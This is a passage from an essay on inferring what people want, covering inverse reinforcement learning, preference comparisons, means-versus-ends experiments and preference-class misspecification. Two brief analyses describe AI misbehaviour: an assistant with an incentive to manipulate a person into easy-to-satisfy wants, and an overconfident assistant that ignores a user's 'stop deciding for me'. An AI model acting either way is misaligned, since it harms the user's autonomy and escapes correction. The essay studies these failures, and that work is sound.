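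*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the behaviour of two noisily rational agents with the same rewards determines the reward function except for a constant, if their environments or discount rates differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple test of the environments that determines exactly when this works. It also gives conditions under which data from several people are enough to plan in a new environment even though they don't determine the rewards.

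Cao and colleagues assumed that a reward depends only on the state and the action. But Clara's rewards depend on where each step leads, and such rewards cancel in every environment with the same discount factor. If a landslide blocks the road beyond the inn, she still can't get more than 0 by setting out. To tell Clara from Ben, an observer would instead need their patience to change. With a discount factor of 0.5, walking to the inn and staying there is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 4, so an impatient Clara, unlike an impatient Ben, would set out despite the landslide. In practice, the observer would probably have to find two people who differ in patience and assume that they have the same tastes.

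The gaps also make it risky to learn a person's rewards in one setting and use them in another. Suppose a system infers that Eva gets 1,000 when the bus is on time and −990 when it is late. That also averages 5, so it fits all her choices so far. If the bus becomes one percentage point less reliable, the system calculates its value to her as 0.49 × 1,000 − 0.51 × 990 = −14.9, while its real value has fallen only from 5 to 4.9. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an arbitrarily small change in the environment's dynamics can cause such failures, as can a change in the discount factor. In the original setting, however, noisily rational behaviour is enough to rank every policy correctly.

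A designer could avoid this failure by limiting the size of the rewards, since nobody gets a reward of 1,000 from a punctual bus. But the limit would be an assumption about Eva that didn't come from her choices.

### The same behaviour with the opposite wants

So far the observer has known how the person gets from her wants to her actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which that is unclear. A person gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the benefits. She divides a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists find fits people better than discounting by a constant factor. Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home.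 After she buys it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

Her behaviour depends on how she handles this change of mind. If she sticks to her first plan, she buys and exercises. If she doesn't foresee the change, she buys and goes home. If she foresees it, she never buys. An observer who assumed she was consistent would explain the unused membership by supposing that she likes having one. Skalse and Abate show that an observer of noisy versions of any of these three kinds of behaviour generally can't infer her rewards precisely enough to work out what she would do if she discounted in the ordinary, consistent way.

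Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the problem in its most general form. They call whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour her planner. It contains all her skill, biases and mistakes, so explaining her behaviour means finding both a planner and a reward function. Here are four explanations of why Ben walks to the chapel:

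- He wants to reach it, and he plans well.
- He wants to avoid it, and he plans perversely, always doing what is worst by his own standards.
- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever his rewards are.
- He gets a reward for each thing he happens to do, and he never looks further than the next step.

Each explanation fits everything Ben does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Ben's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. An assistant that tried to guard against every reward function would also do badly, because whatever it did, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the greatest possible.

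Watching Ben in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. If the road closes and Ben stays at home, the perverse planner with reversed rewards also produces that choice. More environments could separate the two Evas because we held the planner fixed and changed only the bus service. If any planner is allowed, all four explanations fit each new observation.

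We can't appeal to evolution to rule out creatures that always do what they like least, either. A perverse Ben who dreads food would eat whenever the ordinary Ben does, and would survive just as well.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and its rewards by the length of the shortest program that produces both. A program that contains the true explanation of Ben can work out his behaviour by running the planner on the rewards. A few more lines turn that behaviour into a planner that copies it and a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The copying explanation is therefore never much more complex than the true one.

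A planner that only copies people's choices is probably much shorter to describe than the true explanation, which has to separate people's wants from their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The copying planner only has to reproduce the prices, while the true explanation also has to specify how much of each price came from the digits and how much from wanting the item. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the copying planner is shorter but do not prove it.

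The perverse explanation is about as long as the true one, since they differ only by two minus signs. Choosing the simpler explanation therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The argument depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program, but they would already have to know the true explanation.

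Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the copying planner. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex rules out these particular explanations, but it allows others in which the planner copies Ben's behaviour in some situations and the rewards favour whatever he does in the rest.

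### Assumptions that would break the tie

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think that a few simple ones, with enough data, might suffice to infer what people want. A designer would still have to choose whose assumptions to use. In studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, though some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

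Most methods for learning rewards assume that people are noisily rational. This assumption excludes the perverse planner, but it treats systematic mistakes as preferences. A less demanding approach starts from noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to the errors a person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the rewards in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties.

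Another reply is that we could look at how the person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand. For this one decision, her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wants the money.

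We could also watch her in a game where she knows Bob's cards. That would settle the matter for most observers, but only because they assume she acts sensibly on what she knows. Examining her brain requires an assumption too, since we would have to establish which processes represent the cards and which represent Bob.

The same ambiguity affects any assistant that can influence the person it serves. Suppose it shows Clara a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. Her purchase could mean that the advertisement gave her a new want, which she now pursues rationally, or that it made her act against the wants she already had. An assistant that gives some weight to the new want may have an incentive to manipulate her, because it can give her a want that is very easy to satisfy.

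### What choices between clips can add

Marklund and Van Roy reach a more hopeful result by adding assumptions. They consider a person who compares clips, and they prove an alignment theorem from two axioms.

The first axiom requires that some reward function *r* express the person's ranking of endless trajectories and lotteries over them. She must prefer the lottery with the higher average reward per step and, when the averages are equal, the one whose rewards exceed that average by more in total.

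The second axiom connects this ranking to her choices between clips. She must have in mind one way the future unfolds, meaning a policy and a picture of how the world works. She then prefers clip A to clip B exactly when she prefers the endless future that begins with A to the one that begins with B, where both continue as she imagines.

The theorem has two parts. First, some reward function *r* and value function V together reproduce all her choices between clips, when each clip is scored by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards inside it plus the value of its last state. Second, for any such pair, *r* correctly ranks the endless futures.

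Ben and Clara show how this can work. Marklund and Van Roy don't discount in the long run, so Clara's rewards here are 5 for reaching the inn, 5 for reaching the chapel, 0 for waiting and −5 for going back. From home, she and Ben still rank every plan alike. Each of them then compares two clips, one of the day's walk from home to the inn and one of a single moment at the inn. Both clips end at the inn, so whatever the viewer expects to happen next adds the same amount to both. Ben is indifferent between them, and Clara prefers the walk by 5. They never face this choice on the road, because a traveler can't choose to have started at the inn.

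This also explains why false beliefs don't stop the assistant from learning what Clara wants. If she wrongly thinks that the chapel has burned down, both clips lose the same amount of value, and she still prefers the walk by 5. In the general proof, her beliefs affect the recovered rewards only through the average reward she expects. The proof subtracts this average from every step, which doesn't change the ranking of endless futures. Her other beliefs go into V, and the assistant can discard V and plan with its own knowledge of the world. By contrast, if Ben thought the chapel had burned down, he would stay at home, and an observer who only watched his behavior might conclude that he had never wanted to go.

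Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two people made different choices between clips, but the system recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a world with 25 squares. The system learned more slowly when expectations about the future weighed more heavily in the choices. Showing only pairs of clips that ended in the same place sped up learning.

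### What the two axioms assume away

Under the first axiom, the person has a reward function. This excludes gaps and cycles in her ranking. It also excludes wishes like Alice's for her weekend, unless the states record the day before. Marklund and Van Roy say that they assume this condition rather than derive it from simpler ones. They also consider it a strong assumption that rewards depend only on states the system can observe, because this excludes wishes like Alice's that her friend be sincerely fond of her.

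The second axiom requires the person to expect each state to recur with the same long-run frequency no matter where a clip ends. This is reasonable for a robot moving on a grid, but when someone in a clip loses a leg or a friend dies, the effects last. The person must also have fixed beliefs about how the world works. If a clip unexpectedly showed her that a medicine is effective, she would revise her expectations about other clips, which the basic model doesn't allow. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain and learn from what they see.

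Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains. If a person always picked the clip she liked less, the system would infer her rewards with every sign reversed, and the mistake could not be detected from her choices. Marklund and Van Roy exclude this case by assuming that, more than half the time, people choose the clip they prefer. This assumption is normative, but it is much weaker than assuming that people plan well, and few people would dispute it.

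### People who are still learning what they like

All these methods assume that the person's wants are settled and that she knows them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she wants. In their example, a customer of a film service is trying different genres. She knows how much she enjoys each film, but the service sees only which films she chooses.

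Abdel Sadek and colleagues first suppose that the customer is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per film, compared with always choosing her best genre, shrinks towards zero. The service can then do almost as well as she does by predicting that her favourite genre is the one she watched last. But it can't learn how much she likes the other genres. If she watches a thriller every night, she may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like all genres equally. She loses nothing in either case, so both fit the assumption. They prove that whatever method the service uses, there is some no-regret customer for whom its error in estimating her rewards never shrinks on average.

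The service can learn much more from a customer who keeps choosing noisily while her estimates of her own tastes become accurate. In the long run, the logarithm of how often she watches a genre increases linearly with how much she likes it. If she settles at 60 per cent thrillers, 30 per cent comedies and 10 per cent westerns, and the service knows that the noise has its standard size, then she values thrillers about 0.7 more than comedies (the logarithm of 2) and comedies about 1.1 more than westerns (the logarithm of 3). Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the average error of this method shrinks as she watches more films, as long as her own estimates improve quickly enough. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every genre, and it is weak for genres she rarely chooses. They concede that real people don't fit the model exactly, since a perfectly noisy chooser would have to know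 each option's exact value.

This result doesn't separate ends from means. When one choice affects the next, the method estimates the total value of an action, including whatever the person expects it to lead to. If Ben and Clara were learning about their route, the method would estimate how much better going on from the inn is than staying, which is the same for both.

Watching Clara and Ben from their first day might not show whose preference for the inn is basic. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared two learning programs of the same type. One received shaping rewards, while the other started with higher estimates of the value of certain states, equal to their potentials. Wiewiora proved that the two made the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad range of ways of choosing actions, nobody could distinguish their behaviour.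 If people learned as these programs do, and Clara enjoyed reaching the inn while Ben merely began with a hunch, worth 5, that it would lead to something good, the two would behave alike from the start.

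## Which interviews and experiments can separate ends from means?

Someone who only watches Ben and Clara on their route will never learn which of them enjoys reaching the inn. But an interviewer or experimenter can change what a thing leads to, in reality or in the person's imagination, and check whether the person still wants it.

Alice picked vegetables over ice cream 73 per cent of the time because their health benefit, worth 3 to her, outweighed her preference for the taste of ice cream, worth 2. An experimenter could convince her that vegetables do nothing for her health, or give her a pill that provides the whole benefit whatever she eats. Either way, the two foods would differ for her only in taste, and the same model of noisy choice predicts that she would pick vegetables 12 per cent of the time. If she had been eating them for the taste, neither change would affect her choices.

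The result is easier to interpret when the preference disappears than when it survives. If Alice stops eating vegetables once she has the pill, she was probably eating them for whatever the pill supplies. If she keeps eating them, she may like the taste, but she may also doubt the pill, want to please her mother, or be acting from habit.

### Asking why

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a short guide for oil and gas engineers, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls basic preferences fundamental objectives and instrumental ones means objectives. His interviews start with a list of everything a person hopes to achieve by a decision. For each item, the interviewer asks why the person cares about it. If the answer names another objective, the interviewer draws an arrow to it. If the person has no further reason, the item is a candidate for a fundamental objective.

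Keeney's example is a company planning an oil pipeline. His objectives form this network:

| Objective | Why the company cares about it |
|---|---|
| Follow authorised safety procedures | It improves the quality of construction |
| Ensure quality construction | It prevents accidents |
| Minimise accidents | It saves lives, protects the environment and keeps the pipeline running |
| Keep the pipeline running | It lowers repair costs and raises revenue |
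| Save lives, protect the environment, limit costs, earn revenue | Fundamental |

Hume's man who exercises gave a single chain of reasons, but here the reasons branch. Preventing accidents serves three other objectives, so an engineer who found another way to keep the pipeline running would still need to prevent accidents.

The network stops at revenue, which few people want for its own sake. In his 1992 book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney accepts that an end in one decision is a means in a wider one. He gives the example of the American environmental regulator, which might aim to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the illness it causes. An official who controls only emissions can treat reducing them as the end, but one who can also reduce exposure in other ways should not. So "fundamental" in Keeney's sense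 means fundamental for the decision at hand. An assistant that reused such an objective in a new decision could make the same mistake as the climber who stayed on the slope.

The interviewer has to draw a new network for each person. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of "increase my knowledge", which is a means for a student who only wants a pay rise and an end for one who enjoys knowing things.

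### Where the answers go wrong

When people are asked to list what they want, they leave out much of it. Bond and colleagues asked business students to imagine choosing their business school again and to write down every objective that mattered. The students then ticked the relevant items on a prepared list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly had written down 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6, including 7.6 that they had not written down. When they ranked the items, 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

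Students may have ticked some items only because they were on the list, since agreeing that "personal growth potential" matters doesn't require giving anything up. That explanation is less convincing for items they ranked among their top five. But, as with the values cards, suggesting ends to people may also give them new ones.

People can also be mistaken about their reasons, so an interviewer who asks "why?" may record false ones. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the rejected photograph, then asked why the volunteer had chosen it. The volunteers noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. On the others they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

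Asking people why they do something can mislead, because it suggests that there must be a further reason. A woman who simply likes walking may answer "for the exercise", and an assistant that then records walking as a means to fitness may buy her a treadmill. A better question is whether she would still walk if it did nothing for her fitness, which is a verbal version of the removal test. But she then has to predict her own behaviour, and her prediction may be wrong if she likes to think of herself as someone who loves walking.

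Keeney advises interviewing group members separately, because in a discussion they anchor on one another's ideas. A person interviewed alone can presumably also anchor on examples the interviewer offers.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists can't ask a rat why it presses a lever, so they change the value of what the lever brings. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments, researchers began using this method, called outcome devaluation, in the 1980s. The version in *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, a study of inflammation and habits, is typical:

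1. The rats learn to press a lever for sugar solution.
2. Away from the lever, they drink the solution freely for half an hour on each of three days. After each session, half of them get an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and the other half get harmless salt water.
3. The lever returns for ten minutes, on two occasions, and the researchers count the presses. No sugar arrives.

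The experimenters withhold the sugar during the test because otherwise a rat could learn then that the lever now brings something disgusting. When no sugar comes, the rats that had been ill can press less than the others only by combining two things they learned separately, that the lever brings sugar and that sugar is now unpleasant. A rat that does this was pressing the lever as a means of getting sugar.

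Other designs rule out simpler explanations, such as illness making a rat sluggish in general. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) trained rats with both food pellets and a sweet solution, then spoiled only one of them and compared each rat's presses for the two. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) used drinking instead of illness. Before one test, the mice spent 45 minutes drinking the flavour they had been working for, and before another test they drank a different flavour. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. They drank about the same amount on both days, so a full stomach doesn't explain the difference.

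In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats with 16 training sessions pressed a lever less once the reward was spoiled, while rats with 31 sessions kept pressing. Psychologists call the persistent pressing a habit, meaning that the lever triggers the movement whether or not the animal still wants the reward. But these rats also pass the removal test, so judged by that test alone, they would seem to enjoy pressing levers for its own sake, as Allport's sailor loved the sea after he no longer needed the wages.

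Rats with only two or eight training sessions also kept pressing after the reward was spoiled, but they showed no clear preference for the trained lever over an unfamiliar one. This suggests they kept pressing because they hadn't yet learned which lever brought the sugar.

One way to distinguish a habit from a basic preference is to make the animal do something new, such as climbing a barrier to reach the lever. A rat that wanted to press the lever would have a reason to climb, but a habit tied to the familiar situation wouldn't give it one. The sailor would pass this kind of test if he went to the trouble and expense of returning to sea.

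Experiments on people have given mixed results. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty trained volunteers to press buttons for sweets and corn chips, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Volunteers with one day of practice then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to produce habits. So a few extra days of practice may not be enough to create a strong habit in a laboratory, but an assistant still can't rule out habit when interpreting what someone has done every morning for twenty years.

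Devaluation also tests only one link at a time. It can show that a rat presses for the sugar, but not whether the rat wants the sugar for its taste or its calories. An experimenter would need another test for that, perhaps with a calorie-free sweetener.

### Paying to be the one who decides

Many people want to be in charge, perhaps because they expect to make better decisions than somebody else would, or because they value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to measure how much people value the right to decide, apart from its practical benefits.

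An experiment paired people as principals and agents. One of the two chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal could make this decision herself or hand it to the agent. She named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand it over, and the rules gave her a reason to name it truthfully. She therefore treats deciding herself as equally good as letting the agent decide with exactly that effort.

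The experimenters later offered her the two arrangements as plain lotteries, with the same chances and the same payments to both people, but no decision for anyone to make. She named the certain sum that would be as good as each lottery. Suppose she valued the lottery from her own decision at £10 and the one from the agent's decision at £11.70. She had treated the two arrangements as equal when one of them let her decide, so deciding must have been worth £1.70 to her.

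The average gap was about 17 per cent, and a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. Dislike of risk and concern for the agent's pay don't explain the gap, because they affect the prices of both lotteries. The principal's guess about how hard the agent would work doesn't matter either, because she sets a minimum level of effort.

This method finds a basic preference by subtraction, so the 17 per cent includes the effect of every motive the experimenters didn't remove. Some principals may have enjoyed choosing. Others may have disliked being subject to another person's choice, or dreaded blaming themselves for trusting the wrong agent. An assistant would need to know which, because someone who only dislikes being under another person's control might be happy to let a computer pick at random, but someone who enjoys choosing would not. Replacing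 the agent with a random device would help distinguish these motives.

The value of deciding also seems to depend on the setting. When economists later ran this kind of test on teams, those that made decisions smoothly often placed no measurable value on the right to decide, while those with conflicts valued it very highly. The 17 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what deciding is worth to a particular person on a particular occasion.

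### Paying for useless information

People usually want information because it helps them choose. To find out whether they also want it for other reasons, an experimenter can offer information that arrives too late to help, or that couldn't change anything.

Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff separated ends from means in a 2017 study. Participants held a lottery ticket and could learn the result now or later. Some paid to learn it sooner, though this would not change the prize, and participants were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. In a second experiment, participants could pay to avoid being tested for a herpes virus. They were three times as likely to do so for HSV-2, the more feared type, as for HSV-1.

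The lottery result had some practical use, because a winner could start planning how to spend the money, and planning matters more with a larger prize. Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter had run a tighter test in 2010. Their participants paid to learn how likely a choice they were about to make was to be right, even though they would have made the same choice whatever they learned. The objection doesn't apply to the herpes experiment, where the result would have been useful because an infected person can seek treatment or warn a partner. Those who paid to avoid it gave up useful information as well as the money.

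None of this proves that people want knowledge for its own sake. Ganguly and Tasoff suggest that people enjoy looking forward to good things and dread bad ones, which would make information a means to pleasant feelings. The experimenters removed one practical use of the information and found another purpose it might serve. To go further, they would have to offer people knowledge that they could not use and would feel nothing about, and it is hard to think of any.

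### The experience machine, forwards and backwards

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. While connected, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, when you were really floating in a tank. The machine supplies all the pleasant experiences that friendship and achievement lead to, much as the pill supplies the health benefits of vegetables. If people wanted friends only for those experiences, they should connect. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

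De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the experience machine question by asking people to imagine that they had been living in the machine by mistake and to choose between staying and returning to reality. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose to return. That fell to 41 per cent when he said their real life was nothing like the one they had known, and to 13 per cent when he said they would wake up in a prison.

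De Brigard explains these answers by status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever one already has. People who refuse Nozick's machine already live in reality, so this bias would make them refuse whether or not they cared about reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that risk aversion may also play a part, and he points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

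Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also argues that status quo bias is the best explanation of why people refuse the machine. In his surveys, changes to the scenario raised the share of people who favoured the machine by 40 percentage points. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 points, having people choose for a stranger rather than themselves added 12, and describing the stranger so that neither life was the status quo added another 12. Some people may also refuse because of the tank and the wires. When Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered people a pill that would have a similar effect, more of them accepted.

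But people can have good reasons to want to keep the life they have. *Experience machine experiments* recounts the philosopher Basil Smith's argument that people may choose to stay because they want to keep their existing relationships. If someone wants those relationships for their own sake, their preference for the status quo isn't a bias, and an experimenter who corrected for it would remove one of the ends that the thought experiment was meant to find.

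The surveys also report percentages for a group, but an assistant needs to know what one person prefers. Someone who would refuse to enter the machine and would also choose to leave it prefers reality from either starting point, so status quo bias can't explain both answers. In Weijers's survey, 84 per cent refused Nozick's original offer, and in De Brigard's neutral version, 54 per cent chose to return to reality. If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least 38 per cent would have chosen reality both times. This is a rough estimate, because the surveys used different people. Asking each person both questions would be a better test, although she might try to make her second answer fit her first.

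### Interviews run by language models

A trained interviewer can question only a few people a day, so researchers have tried to automate laddering, the market researchers' method of repeatedly asking "why?". *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), an announcement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche's chatbot, Ladderbot, drew twice as many answers from participants and made them about 30 per cent longer. This shows that people will talk to such a program at length, but a longer answer can still be a rationalisation.

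It is hard to check whether an interviewer has found someone's real reasons, because the right answers aren't known. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the person with a script that plays a software user. The script starts with a vague complaint and gives the user's underlying need only if the interviewer asks good questions. If the questions are generic, it repeats itself or returns to earlier, dismissive answers. Four language models conducted 216 interviews using three ways of questioning, while another model checked for conversations that drifted off the subject.

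The interviewers reached what they judged to be the end of the chain in 99.1 per cent of the interviews, but reached the scripted final answer in only 81.0 per cent. They often mistook a middle link for the last one. When the scripted user was terse, some interviewers finished in four exchanges, the fewest possible, but missed the answer in a third of the interviews. An interviewer that stops too early records a means as an end, and the mistake may not be visible in the finished transcript.

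These results come from a favourable case, because the answers were scripted. Each interview had a fixed final answer, and no reasons were invented to please the interviewer. The final answers were software requirements that nobody wants for their own sake, such as adding patients' height and weight to a table. So Aithal and colleagues measured how well a model follows a chain of reasons to its planned end, which is easier than finding a real person's ends.

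Models also mix up means and ends when they write objectives themselves. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, asked GPT-4o Mini to list the objectives for six organisational decisions. Experts had already published carefully argued lists for each. Even when the prompts explained the difference between fundamental and means objectives and asked for only fundamental ones, the model's lists contained many means. For self-driving cars, for example, the model proposed minimising response time, which matters because it prevents crashes. The detailed prompts improved only 15 of the 54 ratings and lowered six.

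Keeney thought the model's two lists for evacuating buildings were better than most individuals could write, but unfit for evaluating alternatives because they included means. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, the lists improved significantly when the researchers combined step-by-step reasoning with an expert's criticism. GPT-4o Mini is far behind the models of late 2026, which may follow the instruction better. But a better model would still list what organisations of that kind usually want, and would have to question Alice to learn what she wants.

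A chatbot could ask Alice a removal question for every arrow in her network, such as whether she would still want the vegetables if a pill gave her the same benefit. It could then compare her answers with what she does later. The values-card study had no later choices to compare with its participants' answers.

### What each method can show

| Method | How it removes the usual reason | What it can show | What it can mistake for an end |
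|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated "why?" | The person imagines or explains the link | A whole network of objectives, at little cost | An invented reason, or a link where the questions stopped too soon |
| Outcome devaluation | The experimenter spoils what the action brings | That an action was a means to a particular reward | A habit, or an action whose result the subject hasn't learned |
| Decision-rights experiment | The experimenter prices the same outcomes with nobody deciding | How much money people give up for the right to decide | Any motive left in the remainder, such as fear of self-blame |
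| Useless information | The experimenter offers facts that can't improve a choice | That people want to know, or not to know, for reasons besides deciding well | A wish for pleasant anticipation or relief from dread |
| Experience machine | The person imagines having the experiences without the reality | Whether a preference survives when the starting point changes | Attachment to the status quo, or dislike of the machine |

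Because these methods fail in different ways, combining them is more informative than repeating one. An interview is a good place to start because it suggests which links are worth testing. Suppose Alice tells her assistant that she eats vegetables because she likes them. The assistant could suggest that, for a few months, she take a supplement she trusts to provide the same health benefits. If she keeps buying vegetables, health was not her only reason. If she also tries unfamiliar vegetable recipes and goes to another shop when hers has none, habit is a poor explanation too. She might still eat them to please her mother, which the assistant could partly check by noticing what she cooks when her mother is away.

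## What is lost when implausible preferences are ruled out in advance?

Tests like these can only check explanations that somebody has thought of. Alice's assistant considered taste, health, habit and her mother. If she buys vegetables for another reason, the tests will at best show that none of these four explanations fits. A system that learns automatically is even more limited, because its designer fixes its preference class, the set of preferences it can consider, before it sees any data.

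### A wish that isn't on the list

Suppose an assistant is learning what to serve Alice for dinner, and its designer allowed only two possibilities, that she likes soup or that she likes salad. The assistant initially gives each a probability of one half and assumes that people pick the dish they like four times in five. Over 100 evenings, Alice chooses soup 60 times and salad 40 times.

In fact she has no favourite. She wants to eat whatever she has chosen herself, and her choices follow her mood. The wish isn't far-fetched, since most principals in the decision-rights experiment valued making the decision themselves, beyond the practical benefit of doing so.

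By Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Each soup multiplies the odds in favour of "likes soup" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each salad divides them by 4. There are 20 more soups than salads, so the odds are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. The assistant is now practically certain of "likes soup", which is wrong, though less wrong than the other hypothesis.

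If the true hypothesis gives each dish an even chance, it makes these 100 choices about 4,700 times as probable as "likes soup" does. But its probability started at 0, so no evidence can raise it. If the designer had given it one chance in a million, the assistant would still have favoured "likes soup" after 100 dinners. After 200 dinners in the same proportions, it would have been 98 per cent sure of the true hypothesis.

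An assistant this certain expects to gain almost nothing from being corrected. Say the right dish is worth 10 to Alice, the wrong one 0, and the annoyance of a question −0.1. At even odds, asking which dish she likes raises the expected value of dinner from 5 to 10. At a trillion to one, asking raises it by about a hundred-billionth, which is too little to justify the annoyance. If she says "stop deciding for me", the odds stay the same, because she is equally likely to say that under either hypothesis. An objection can only shift belief among the hypotheses a system has, so it can't correct an error that all of them share.

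Now the assistant serves soup without asking. Four evenings out of five, Alice sends it back and takes salad, which the assistant counts as a vote for salad. Soup's lead of 20 votes disappears in about 34 evenings. The assistant then serves salad, and she sends that back too. It can keep switching between the two dishes for years, and its only reason to let her choose will be to find out which dish she likes.

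### Where more data leads

The same thing happens in the systems that learn from people's choices between texts. Nearly all of them fit the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for noisy choice, which gives each text one score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what this procedure learns when no set of scores fits the choices. With unlimited data, it finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data.

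The best-fitting model can still predict poorly. Suppose Alice picks letter A over letter B 90 per cent of the time, and B over C 90 per cent of the time. She picks A over C only 60 per cent of the time, because they differ in so many ways that she finds them hard to compare. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.76 apart. The model then predicts 68 per cent for A over B, 68 per cent for B over C and 82 per cent for A over C, so its strongest prediction is for the pair on which she is least decided. If the developer never shows her A and C together, the model fits her other choices perfectly and predicts that she would pick A over C 99 per cent of the time.

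Pukdee and colleagues showed this limit with artificial data. They generated two sets of choices, one that followed the model and one that didn't, designed so that the same scores fitted both best. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether the scores converged would not notice the problem.

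Scores can represent the choices exactly if the preferred and rejected texts arise independently of each other for a given request. A developer who makes the better text by editing the worse one breaks that condition, and should suspect that a model based on scores doesn't fit.

### Two patterns that expected utility excludes

Economists have long experience of a class that was too narrow. After 1944 most of them came to accept expected utility as an account of rational choice, and many as a description of real choices too. The French economist Maurice Allais objected in 1953 with a pair of questions. Picture a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

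| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and D's prize is five times as big. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Then A beats B only if 0.11 × *u*(100) is greater than 0.1 × *u*(500), and D beats C only if 0.11 × *u*(100) is smaller, so no utility function allows both preferences. The two questions differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Within each question those tickets pay the same under both options, so the Independence axiom requires a person to ignore them.

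A learner restricted to expected utility must give A the same advantage over B as it gives C over D. If someone picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and D over C 80 per cent of the time, the best fit is an advantage of zero. That fit describes her as indifferent in both choices, though she has a clear preference in each.

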